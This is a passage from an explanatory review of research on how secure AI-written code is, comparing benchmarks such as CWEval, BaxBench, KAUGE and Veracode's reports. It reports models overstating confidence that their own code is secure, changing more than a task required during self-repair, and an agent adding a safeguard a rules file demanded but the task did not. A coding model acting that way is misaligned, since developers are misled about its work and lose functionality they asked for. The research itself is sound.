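But DeepSeek was poor at preventing XPath injection (CWE-643), which resembles SQL injection but affects searches of XML documents. Most of the working programs written by DeepSeek's and Google's flagship models were insecure, while OpenAI had solved the problem and Moonshot and Z.ai nearly had. A developer whose program mainly searches XML could therefore make a mistake by choosing a model based on its average score.

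### New versions that got worse

The clearest decline involves resource exhaustion. Santos de Moura and colleagues read the programs and traced the cause to how they search a text. Earlier models wrote code that looked for the exact characters supplied. The newest Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagship models write code that treats the search term as a regular expression, a notation for patterns such as "three digits followed by a letter".

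Letting users search with regular expressions makes the search more flexible, but many regular expression engines try one possible match after another. With certain patterns, each extra character in the text can double the number of possibilities, so even a short text can occupy a server for hours. In the newer models' programs, the user supplies both the pattern and the text, so an attacker has everything needed to cause this. The newer models created the weakness by adding a feature, and their code might well score higher on a functional test because of that feature.

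Programs written by some newer models also handle memory and numbers less securely than those by older models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote no working programs with out-of-bounds reads, but OpenAI's newest models wrote some. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflows among the newest models in each family, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs also ran a user's text as code (CWE-95), a weakness that its predecessor had nearly eliminated. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini for most of the 16 weaknesses that the researchers examined closely.

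The declines show that an upgrade can bring back an old flaw, but some of these weaknesses have only one or two tasks, which is too few to conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro is generally bad at arithmetic.

### How the language changes the result

Signature checking (CWE-347) shows how much the programming language can matter. Many websites give users a signed token when they log in, and the browser sends it back with each request. The website checks the signature, which depends on a secret key, to make sure nobody has altered the token. The token also names the algorithm that produced the signature, so secure code accepts only the algorithm that the website uses.

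Across all 32 models, 73% of working programs in Go and 71% in C failed this security test, compared with only 4% in Python. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the insecure programs checked the signature with the key but accepted any HMAC algorithm. The Python library reads a token only if the programmer specifies an algorithm, so almost every Python program included `algorithms=["HS256"]`.

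An attacker would still need the key to forge an HMAC signature, so this is less serious than accepting unsigned tokens. The low rate in Python is weak evidence that the models understood the danger, because a program without the setting wouldn't have worked.

In Python, 80% of the programs that loaded YAML (a data format) were insecure, compared with none in JavaScript, whose YAML library is safe by default. The Python prompt imported an unsafe loader, and most programs used it. The one in five that called a safe function instead all passed. The result partly reflects the prompt, but developers' existing code often contains unsafe functions too, and a model may copy them in the same way.

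A similar effect explains some of the results for path traversal. The C and C++ programs for unpacking an archive followed an example in the prompt that didn't check file paths. In Go, where there was no example to copy and no ready-made function, most programs included their own check.

C had the highest rate of insecure programs for 27 of the 32 models. Escaping text from users was a bigger problem than memory safety. Python and Go programs can do it with a single call, but in C the model has to write the escaping function itself. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always prevented cross-site scripting in Go and Python, but never in its working C programs. Memory errors, the best-known danger of C, don't explain its high rate, because the tasks devoted to memory safety form a separate group, which had the lowest rate of insecure programs for every model.

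### What the Bochum study revised

Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues introduced the functionality-security gap in an earlier study, *Smarter, but Not Safer* (2026). They also used *CWEval*, testing four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama with 10 programs per task. With one attempt, the gap for GPT narrowed from 0.360 to 0.144, close to the fall from 0.30 to 0.13 in the Bochum study. It also narrowed significantly for Claude, but not for Llama. Both studies found that log injection and response splitting persisted and that out-of-bounds reads increased in the newest commercial models.

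Llama was the only open family in the earlier study, so its results suggested open models were falling behind. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested five other open families, and all five narrowed the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap of 0.28 is close to the 0.296 that Cannavale and colleagues found for Llama 4 Scout. Signature checking is the only weakness on which the commercial families clearly improved more than the open ones.

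The newer study also revises the conclusion in the earlier one's title. It finds that models are getting safer in absolute terms, but in some families the share of working programs rises almost as fast, so the gap between the two stays wide. The studies also reach different conclusions about programming languages. Cannavale and colleagues averaged each language's results over all weaknesses and found similar trends across languages, but those averages don't show differences on individual weaknesses, such as the one between Go and Python on signatures. The Bochum study left out Claude and Llama because the earlier one had covered them, so it doesn't replace the earlier results for those two families.

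### Veracode's results

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* tests models on 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four languages (Python, JavaScript, C# and Java). Each task is a function with part of the code replaced by a comment describing what the missing code should do. Veracode compiles the completed function if necessary and checks it with its own static analysis program. The company does not run functional tests, but it read a small sample of the output and found that models very rarely avoided a vulnerability by failing to do the task.

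The average pass rate was 55% in the first edition, in July 2025, and 56% a year later. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported that progress had stalled. Three months later, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%, the first meaningful gain. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest pass rate, at 73%.

The best score has hardly changed in a year. Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5, and the best score is now 73%. The increase of one percentage point is less than one of the 80 tasks. The press release describes 73% as a record but gives the previous high as 68%, which omits both of these earlier scores.

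The results by weakness have changed very little. The table's 2025 figures come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, and its October 2026 figures come from Vonk (2026), *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.

| Weakness | 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 85.6% | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 80.4% | 82.5% | 83.7% |
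| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 13.5% | 15.4% | 18% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 12% | 12.4% | 12.6% |

A model that always avoided the first two weaknesses and never avoided the last two would score exactly 50%. Six of the 11 models tested for the July 2026 edition scored between 50% and 53%. The average score was 30% for Java and between 57% and 63% for the other three languages.

Vonk, a developer and blogger, noticed that the October scores for the four weaknesses average 50.4%, well below the headline figure of 62%. He suggests that Veracode may have weighted the results or used unequal numbers of tasks, but the published design has 20 tasks for each weakness.

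A likelier explanation is that the headline score covers only the newest models, while the scores by weakness include older ones. In July, the headline score of 56% was the average of the 11 new models, and the graphs by weakness went back to models from 2023. This may not fully explain the gap, because the 2025 scores by weakness also average only 48%, compared with a headline score of 55%.

If the table's averages include older models, they greatly understate recent progress. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 50% of cross-site scripting tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60%, several times the average in the table. Some of the changes in this test reflect only a few tasks. The Python score rose from 70% to 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol, equivalent to three more tasks out of 20, while the Java and C# scores did not improve.

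### How both sets of results can be right

The choice of tasks explains much of the difference between the two series. Half of Veracode's tasks involve log injection or cross-site scripting, so progress on other weaknesses has limited effect on its average. The Bochum study's tasks cover 31 weaknesses, including several on which most model families improved, and its languages include C, C++ and Go but not Java or C#. Scores for a single model can differ just as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code that worked and was secure about 66% of the time in the Bochum study. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports 24% to 36% for four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a study funded by the security company Checkmarx.

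Static analysis and attacks can also give different results for the same program. But the attacks in the Bochum study revealed log injection in nearly every model's code, so the low score Veracode reported for that weakness isn't just the result of a strict scanner.

Veracode's headline average covered 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from adding stronger models, as Vonk points out. Adding weaker models can have the opposite effect, keeping the average flat while every family improves. Santos de Moura and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each model with its predecessors in the same family.

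The two groups' results largely agree on the models both tested. Among the newest flagships in the Bochum study, GPT-5.6 Sol had the narrowest gap and Gemini 3.1 Pro the widest. In Veracode's test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the bottom group. Neither group found an overall improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models scored 70% in Veracode's test, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly wider gap than GPT-5 in the Bochum study.

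### Why some weaknesses persist

The *GenAI Code Security Report* attributes the low scores to a limit on what models can work out from a single function. It argues that preventing cross-site scripting or log injection requires identifying which values come from users, and that the code that shows this may be in another file. The July edition concludes that more training data won't solve the problem.

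This explanation fits cross-site scripting better than log injection. Escaping text twice can make a web page display the wrong characters, so the program has to escape it at the right point. Replacing line breaks in a log message is usually harmless, so a model could do it every time without knowing where the message came from. Programmers may leave this step out so often that models have seen few examples of it. Even for cross-site scripting, GPT-5.6 Sol's 60% suggests that the limit is less fixed than Veracode claimed.

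Veracode also has a commercial reason to emphasize what models get wrong. According to Vonk, Veracode's October post concludes that a mid-priced model combined with the company's scanner is a better choice than the best model without a scanner. Veracode also chose the four weaknesses partly because its scanner detects them accurately. That is sensible for a test without human reviewers, but it means the average covers only flaws that the scanner is good at finding.

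## Comparing what a model says with the program it writes

It is hard to tell whether a model applies what it knows when its exam scores and coding results come from different studies. In June 2026, Patir and colleagues gave the same models both kinds of test, using a framework called KAUGE (Knowledge-Actuation Unified Gap Evaluation). The models first answer questions about secure coding principles, then write programs. Two other models check whether those programs apply the principles each task calls for.

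### The questions

A language model wrote KAUGE's 6,382 questions from the OWASP and CERT rules, and a second model discarded any that were unclear or had no definite answer. Many of the questions are easy for someone who has read about security. One describes a web service that returns another user's profile without a permission check, and asks whether the cause is unchecked input or a missing authorization check. Another asks whether two wordings of a rule mean the same thing.

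The main comparison covers four models: Qwen2.5-14B, two versions of it with extra security training (SafeCoder and PurpCodeRL), and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Their average scores were 93.7% to 96.5% on the OWASP rules, 86.6% to 91.1% on the CERT rules for C, and 86.2% to 89.2% on the CERT rules for C++. On the CERT rules, all four did worst at explaining why breaking a rule is harmful. The extra security training made little difference, and PurpCodeRL did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-14B on the OWASP rules.

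In a human check of 100 questions, 93 had the right answer in the answer key and 84 tested the intended rule, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

### The programs

Each model then wrote one program for each of the 119 tasks in CWEval and the 392 in BaxBench, which test whether code works and whether it withstands attacks. Patir and colleagues repeated this with a security reminder, which asked for secure code in the prompt, and with self-criticism, in which the model looked for security problems in its own draft and then revised it. They also ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini inside Codex, a coding agent that gave it access to files and a command line for running programs.

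| Model and help | CWEval: works | CWEval: works and is secure | BaxBench: works | BaxBench: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reminder | 68.1% | 42.9% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, self-criticism | 48.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| SafeCoder | 65.5% | 40.3% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| PurpCodeRL | 51.3% | 30.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 84.9% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
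| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, reminder | 82.4% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, self-criticism | 59.7% | 57.1% | 38.5% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, files and shell | 96.6% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

(An appendix to the paper gives SafeCoder's joint pass rate on BaxBench as 4.8%, not 8.4%.)

The knowledge-actuation gap is

$$\text{gap} = K - A$$

where K is the model's average score on the questions and A is its joint pass rate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's K is 92.3, so its gap on CWEval is 31.8 points without help. With files and a shell, it is only 0.7.

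Patir and colleagues report an average gap of 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench. Averaging the nine rows of the table gives about 39 and 72, so the reported CWEval figure may come from a different set of runs. By either calculation, the gap is much larger for the whole web applications in BaxBench than for the single functions in CWEval.

### What the gap includes

Some of the gap exists because the two scores are on different scales, not because models fail to use what they know. Several question formats have only two possible answers, so a model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 90%. Guessing almost never produces a working program, and one failed test fails the whole task. A task can also depend on several principles. If a model applied each of three principles correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all three right only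 73% of the time.

The gap also includes programs that don't work. On BaxBench, Qwen2.5-14B has a gap of 86.8 points, but applications that worked and then failed a security test account for only 9 of them. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, they account for 18.4 of 58.1 points. Most of the BaxBench gap therefore reflects how hard it is to build a working web application, regardless of security.

Technical faults, rather than the models, may have caused some of these failures. None of the nine set-ups produced a working application in Rust. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini got 32% of its Ruby applications to work without help, but none when it had access to files and a shell. Patir and colleagues count missing programs and missing test results as failures, so a technical fault is a likelier explanation for the Ruby result than a lack of ability.

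CWEval provides better evidence. In that test, 24.4% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's programs worked but were insecure, which accounts for most of the model's 31.8-point gap. But K is an average over hundreds of rules, so it can't show that a model knew the particular rule that one of its programs broke.

### How well question scores predict secure code

Patir and colleagues also compared question scores with joint pass rates for ten models, using a rank correlation. This measures whether the models come in the same order on both tests:

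$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of models and d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between model i's two ranks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship. On CWEval, the squared differences add up to 47.5, which gives a correlation of 0.71. On BaxBench, the correlation is 0.63, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

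The result depends heavily on the three weakest models, CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and PurpCodeRL, which scored lowest on both the questions and CWEval. Without them, the correlation on CWEval falls to about 0.14. The other seven models' question scores all lie between 90.1 and 92.3, too close together to predict much.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5-14B on the questions (90.1 against 90.6), but had higher joint pass rates on CWEval (55.5% against 41.2%) and BaxBench (28.1% against 3.8%). A low question score is therefore a useful warning, but a high one doesn't help a developer choose between two good models.

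### Four outcomes for working code

To find out why programs were secure or insecure, Patir and colleagues used GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. For each of 176 attacks, the two models listed the combinations of principles that would stop it, written as a formula. For example, a program complies with "(A and B) or C" if it applies both A and B, or C alone. The judges then decided whether each working program complied, and GPT-5-nano settled their disagreements. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the program complied and whether the attack succeeded.

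| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Program applies the principles** | Principled success | Compliant but vulnerable |
| **Program does not apply them** | Secure by other means | Actuation failure |

Principled success was the most common outcome. In one task, SafeCoder's program passed a username and password to the database separately from the query, as the rule on parameterized queries requires.

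An actuation failure is the clearest example of a model leaving out a rule it can explain. In another task, SafeCoder's program put a user's text into a web page without escaping it, which left the page open to cross-site scripting. Patir and colleagues say the model can explain escaping, and conclude that it didn't recognize that the rule applied.

The compliant but vulnerable programs show that a model can remember a rule, try to follow it and still get it wrong. In a task on HTTP response splitting, SafeCoder's program had to keep line breaks out of a header. It did check the header's value, but only for whether it could be encoded as UTF-8, the standard way of storing text. Line breaks are perfectly valid in UTF-8, so they passed the check. In simplified form, the difference is:

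```python
# Unsafe: checks the value, but line breaks pass
value.encode("utf-8")

# Safe: rejects the characters that cause the harm
if "\r" in value or "\n" in value:
    raise ValueError("line break in header")
```

The judges gave the program credit for validating its input. A developer skimming the code might do the same, because it contains a check in the expected place. The rule "validate all input" doesn't specify which characters are dangerous in a header, and a model can recite it without working that out. This may be why the questions about why a rule matters are informative, since someone who understands the attack knows what to check for.

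The judges can also mark a secure program as non-compliant because their formula doesn't list the defence it uses. This happened in a path traversal task, where the Codex agent's program checked that the final file path stayed inside the permitted folder. That is a standard defence, and the attack failed. Patir and colleagues accept that the formula has this limitation.

Across all the results for working programs, 1,100 were secure by other means and only 287 were compliant but vulnerable. Some of these classifications will be wrong. In a human check of 100 formulas, 13 lacked a defence that was sufficient to stop the attack. The judges disagreed with each other on 19.5% of their decisions about individual principles, and Patir and colleagues estimate that about 82% of the final verdicts on compliance were right. The examples are therefore more informative than the counts. The gap between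 the question scores and the test results doesn't depend on the judges.

### Models that recognize their own flaws

A more direct way to test for unused knowledge is to show a model the flawed program it wrote and ask what is wrong with it. Blain and Noiseux (2026) did this in *Broken by Default* with 89 programs written by five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A formal verification tool had already found an input that would trigger a flaw in each program. When asked to review their own programs, the models flagged 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o flagged 12 of 18.

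Blain and Noiseux compare the 78.7% with the 55.8% of programs that were flawed in their main test, but the 55.8% comes from a much larger set of tasks and a partly different group of models. The review result is clearer on its own. In all 89 cases the model had written a flawed program, and in most of them it later recognized the program as vulnerable.

The review contained no secure programs, however, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five models here, did this as a judge in the study by Dai and colleagues, and may have done the same here. Without a false alarm rate, the 78.7% is an upper limit on how much the models recognized.

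The proofs also rest on an assumption about arithmetic. Many of the flaws involve a line of C like this one, which reserves memory for n whole numbers of four bytes each:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

With 32-bit arithmetic, the largest possible result is 4,294,967,295, after which the count starts again from zero. If n is 1,073,741,825, the multiplication gives 4, and the program reserves four bytes for over a billion numbers. But on the 64-bit computers that most people now use, C normally does this multiplication with 64 bits, and the result is correct. A proof that assumes 32-bit arithmetic therefore doesn't show that each program is dangerous on an ordinary computer, though Blain and Noiseux did trigger six of seven selected flaws in running programs. They also founded the company that makes the verification tool.

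Newer models behave similarly. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested agents based on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and three other recent models on memory-safety tasks in C and C++. When an agent had written vulnerable code, the researchers asked it to review that code for bugs, and it identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average. When they instead asked why it had written the code that way, it said in 76.5% of cases that it had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but this one is plausible because the agents wrote insecure code more often when the surrounding code was insecure. A model may therefore know the rule but give more weight to the existing code, an explanation that KAUGE can't test because its tasks start without an existing project.

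### What a security reminder changes

If models have knowledge they don't use, a reminder should help, but the results vary widely. In KAUGE, the reminder raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's joint pass rate on CWEval from 60.5% to 72.3%, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's by less than two percentage points. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini went from failing to passing the security test on 20 tasks and from passing to failing on six, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

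Blain and Noiseux also found a small effect when they added a request for secure, production-ready code to 50 prompts. Across five models, the share of flawed programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, or 10 fewer out of 250. The request specifically mentioned integer overflow, but the results for memory allocation hardly changed. Blain and Noiseux suggest that the models learned to leave out the overflow check because most C code does. Another possible explanation is that the check is often unnecessary on 64-bit computers.

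*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* helps explain the variation, because it tested six open models of different sizes and ages on CWEval. It reports the share of tasks on which at least one of the model's ten programs both worked and was secure. A plain request for secure code raised the average from 49.7% to 61.9%. The small Gemma3-4B gained nothing, while the larger and newer Qwen3.6-27B rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. Such a request apparently helps most when the model can already write the secure version.

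The same paper's rise from 21.8% to 84.3% for leading commercial models, described earlier, comes from an unusual set of tasks. Some specify an unsafe method by name, such as using a function that doesn't check length to copy text into a space that is too small. A model that follows the instructions exactly writes a vulnerable program, and the reminder gives it a reason to deviate from them. A small language model judged whether the code was safe, and no test checked whether it worked. This rise therefore doesn't predict how much a reminder would improve ordinary code.

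Reminding a model about security can also make its code less secure. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a report for the consultancy IOActive, tested nine models on 730 prompts with six levels of security guidance. For five of the nine models, adding only "write secure code" gave the worst result of the six levels. With that request, CodeLlama's security score fell from 60.3% to 53.9%, but Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 55.9% to 61.7%. For most models, detailed guidance with examples of secure and insecure code worked better than the bare request.

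Flood's detectors use static analysis and don't test whether the code works, so his scores are less reliable than scores from attacking the code. Without any reminder, CodeLlama, a model from 2023, outscored Claude Opus 4.6, possibly because simpler code gives the detectors less to find. Flood's report also labels the same row of results GPT-4 in one table and GPT-4o in another.

### Naming the danger

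A general reminder leaves the model to work out what could go wrong. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge* makes this a separate step, in which a language model reads only the task and lists the weaknesses a programmer might introduce. A program then looks these up in MITRE's list and adds the official descriptions and remedies to the prompt. On CWEval, this raised the average for the six open models from 61.9% with the plain request to 69.6%.

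An experiment on the paper's other test suggests that the relevance of guidance matters more than its detail. Four open models wrote safe code 91.2% of the time with the full guidance and 88.0% with only the numbers and names of the weaknesses. With randomly chosen weaknesses, the rate was only 44.2%. A name such as "SQL injection" contains no instructions, so the models must already have learned the defence.

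When Patir and colleagues put the relevant principles into the prompt, the benefit disappeared. The share of working programs that were secure rose by 12.4 points, but fewer programs worked, so the joint pass rate fell by 1.1 points. Differences between the two experiments could explain this. The prompt that named weaknesses also told the model to preserve what the program had to do. The model also had ten attempts in that experiment, so one broken program did little harm if another worked. KAUGE allowed only one, which is closer to how developers use these tools.

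### How self-criticism can secure code by breaking it

Self-criticism should work well if models recognize flaws more reliably than they avoid them. In KAUGE, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticized and revised its CWEval programs. The number that both worked and were secure fell from 72 to 68, a difference small enough to be chance. The share of working programs that were secure rose from 71.3% to 95.8%, but the number of working programs fell from 101 to 71.

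One of the broken programs had to encrypt data with AES, a standard method with several modes. The task used CBC, a mode in which each message needs an unpredictable starting value. The safe solution is to choose that value at random and leave the rest unchanged. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to GCM, a more modern mode that also detects tampering. Switching would be good advice for a new system, but the program failed the test, which used CBC to decrypt the data. In a real project, the same change could make existing data unreadable to other programs.

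Qwen2.5-14B did something similar in a task that involved running the command `ls -l`, which lists files with their details. To prevent command injection, it replaced the command with code that read the folder directly. An attacker could no longer insert a command, but the program didn't do what the task required.

In both cases, the model found a real danger and chose a recognized defence, but changed more than necessary. An expert who graded only the explanation might give it full marks. Similarly, on BaxBench, the share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's applications that worked fell from 52.6% to 38.5% after self-criticism. Qwen2.5-14B's joint pass rate rose from 3.8% to 7.4% on the same benchmark, but so few of its applications worked that this is weak evidence of a benefit.

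In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge*, models also wrote safe code more often when the likely weaknesses were named in advance (91.2% of the time) than when they checked and repaired their own drafts (54.9%). With a plain reminder, the figure was 33.9%. Those tests didn't check whether the code worked, so they wouldn't have detected a problem like the one with GCM.

### What files and a shell add

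The largest improvement in KAUGE came from letting the model work as an agent. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's joint pass rate on CWEval rose from 60.5% to 91.6% when the model had access to files and a shell. The model was the same, so its knowledge can't have changed. Patir and colleagues attribute the gain to better software construction, meaning that the agent could assemble and run a complete program.

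This can't be the whole explanation. The share of programs that worked rose by less than 12 points, while the joint pass rate rose by 31. Only about 15% of the model's original programs didn't work. Even if the agent fixed all of those and made them secure, at least 16 points of the rise in the joint pass rate must come from tasks where the model had already written a working but insecure program. The agent didn't see the results of the attacks, so it can't have used them to repair its code. It may have tested its drafts more thoroughly, or Codex's set-up may have encouraged safer code, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

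Flood found a similar effect with a different model. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when he used it directly and 78.7% inside the Codex app. Adding a set of security instructions raised the score to 83.8%, a much smaller gain than the app produced. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 7.5 points inside Claude Code. The detectors have the same weaknesses here, but both studies suggest that the tool a model runs in can matter more than a sentence about security in the prompt.

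The advantage was smaller for whole applications. On BaxBench, access to files and a shell raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's joint pass rate from 34.2% to 41.8%. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested vibe coding, the practice of letting an AI agent write software from plain-language requests, on realistic tasks. It reports that over 70% of the agents' working code contained exploitable vulnerabilities and that the prompts meant to prevent them were inadequate.

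### Whether models know when their code is insecure

A developer could tolerate some insecure programs if the model warned about them. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next could provide such warnings. The models wrote 36,000 programs for 100 security-related Python tasks. In a separate request, each model estimated the probability that its program was secure, assuming the program worked.

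A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that 80% of the programs it gives an 80% chance really are secure. To measure the error, the researchers sorted the programs into ten bands by confidence and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{n_i}{N}\,|a_i-c_i|$$

where N is the total number of programs, n<sub>i</sub> is the number in band i, a<sub>i</sub> is the share of those that were secure, and c<sub>i</sub> is their average confidence. A model that always claimed 90% confidence and was right 20% of the time would have an error of 0.7.

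The error was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, nearly all of it from overconfidence. GPT-4o-mini gave at least 80% confidence to programs that turned out to be insecure in 33.9% of all cases. The paper's discussion treats this as the error rate among its confident answers, which makes the model look much better than it was. Only about 14% of its programs were secure. Even if it had been confident about every one of those, about 71% of its confident answers would have been wrong. (Another table gives 16.9% instead of 33.9% for the same tasks, which would reduce the minimum to about 55%.)

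Part of the overconfidence comes from how the study defines "secure". It counted a program that failed its functional tests as insecure, although the models had answered on the assumption that the program worked. When the researchers kept only the working programs, the models were still too confident, but considerably less so, with errors falling to 0.29 for both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

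They did worse on 125 tasks from real projects, where they had to repair a known vulnerability. The error was about 0.7 for all three. Many of the repairs stopped the project from building, but even among those that didn't, the error was about 0.5.

Siddiq and colleagues also asked the models to repair the programs with low confidence scores. At most 2.4% of the repairs succeeded, and for two of the three models, the attempts broke about 70% of the programs that had worked. The models never fixed a vulnerability that required replacing an unsafe function. Python's `pickle`, for example, can run code hidden in saved data, but the models kept it and added superficial checks around it.

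When the researchers explicitly allowed such replacements, GPT-4o-mini removed the vulnerability in about 35% of cases, but only 4.6% of its programs were both secure and working. As with AES, replacing the unsafe part changed what the rest of the program relied on.

All three models are small or old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's best models. For these three, a reviewer could at most use low confidence to decide which code to check first, and would still need to check the code the model was confident about.

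### Advice on standing instructions

Many coding assistants read standing instructions from a file in the project, so developers don't have to repeat them in every request. OpenSSF's guide recommends using this file for security instructions and keeping them concise, specific and relevant to the project. It warns that irrelevant instructions can lead to unnecessary or incorrect code, as the assistant adds defenses against attacks that can't happen.

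Later evidence largely supports the guide's advice. Naming the relevant weaknesses worked much better than naming random ones, and simply asking for secure code was often the least effective option in Flood's test. However, the guide's own sample is hard to reconcile with its advice. The sample contains dozens of instructions on topics ranging from web pages to smartphones. The guide tells readers to select the parts they need, but anyone who pastes in the whole sample gets the long, unfocused list that the guide warns against.

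OpenSSF also advises against telling the assistant to act as a security expert. It cites an experiment in which this produced more weaknesses on average than any other security prompt tested, though fewer than a prompt that didn't mention security.

The guide's advice on self-criticism needs more caution. It recommends asking the assistant to find problems in its answer and then improve it, based on a study in which this greatly reduced the number of weaknesses relative to the amount of code. That measure doesn't show whether the code still works. KAUGE's results suggest that developers who follow the advice should rerun the functional tests after every revision.

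Some of the sample instructions also ask for things a model may be unable to do. One tells the assistant to "run or simulate" security scanners until the code passes. An agent with a shell can run a scanner, but a chatbot without one can only predict what the scanner would find, using the same knowledge that failed to prevent the flaw. Another instruction asks for the latest stable version of a library, which a model can't know from memory if it came out after the model's knowledge cutoff.

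Few projects give their assistants any security instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study in which 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents had any content about security. Another study covered 12,110 files for the coding tool Cursor and found that about 4.4% of the instructions were about security.

Standing instructions can also conflict with the task. In a small test in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a one-page rules file cut the Codex agent's score on hidden functional tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because the agent added a safeguard that the file required but the task didn't. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) found that requesting production-ready software and using agents set up specifically for security reduced vulnerabilities more than the other measures tested, but didn't eliminate them.

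## Repairs and changes inside real code bases

Developers often ask a model to repair an existing program or add a feature to it, but most of the tests described so far start with a single function or an empty project. Testing on an existing project also makes advice on fixing vulnerabilities easier to check, because the tester can apply a repair and see whether the attack still works. BASKET's graders only read the models' repairs.

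### How a repair test works

A repair test needs a version of the program with a known flaw, a demonstration that triggers the flaw, the project's own tests, and the repair its maintainers adopted. The tester first runs the demonstration on the flawed version to confirm that it triggers the flaw. The model then receives the flawed code and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The tester applies the patch, reruns the demonstration, and runs the project's tests to check whether the patch broke anything else. The maintainers' repair serves as the secure reference solution, as in CWEval.

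According to *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, SEC-bench tests AI agents on real vulnerabilities reproduced in isolated environments. It judges their patches by running an attack as well as the project's tests. It also tests whether agents can write an attack that demonstrates a vulnerability.

Google makes similar checks before it sends AI-written patches to open-source projects. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that Google confirms that each patch compiles, stops the crash and doesn't break anything that worked before. During the trial phase, engineers also read every patch. The patches cover memory errors in C and C++, which suit this method because demonstrating one usually causes a crash that a program can detect.

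### SecCodeBench-V2

*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of writing and repairing code, built by Alibaba and Tsinghua University. Its 98 scenarios come from vulnerabilities in Alibaba's production code and cover 22 CWEs in Java (53 scenarios), Python, C, Go and JavaScript. Models are unlikely to have seen the original code, which was private, although the test is now public.

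Each scenario has four versions. The model either writes a function or repairs a flawed one, with or without a hint about security. In the repair version without a hint, the model is told only to fix "the issues" in the code, so it has to find the vulnerability on its own.

The functional tests run first. If a program fails them, the model is given the error messages and can try again up to three times. Only working programs go on to the security tests, so the scores aren't comparable with those from CWEval, where a program that doesn't work counts as a failure. Some weaknesses, such as weak cryptography or a password stored in the code, are hard to test with an attack, so several models judge the program and the majority verdict is used.

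The model does each version of each scenario ten times. Its score for a version is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the ten runs that pass on scenario i, and w<sub>i</sub> is 4 for a critical vulnerability, 2 for a high one and 1 for a medium one. The overall score gives the versions without hints four times as much weight as those with hints. Because of the severity weights, a model that solved only the 34 critical scenarios would score about 55%.

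The technical report contains no model results. LLM Stats' *SecCodeBench* page, which collects scores, lists only Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, at 68.3%, and doesn't specify which version of the test was used. A single score can't rank models, and Alibaba helped build the test.

### Repairs that pass and are still wrong

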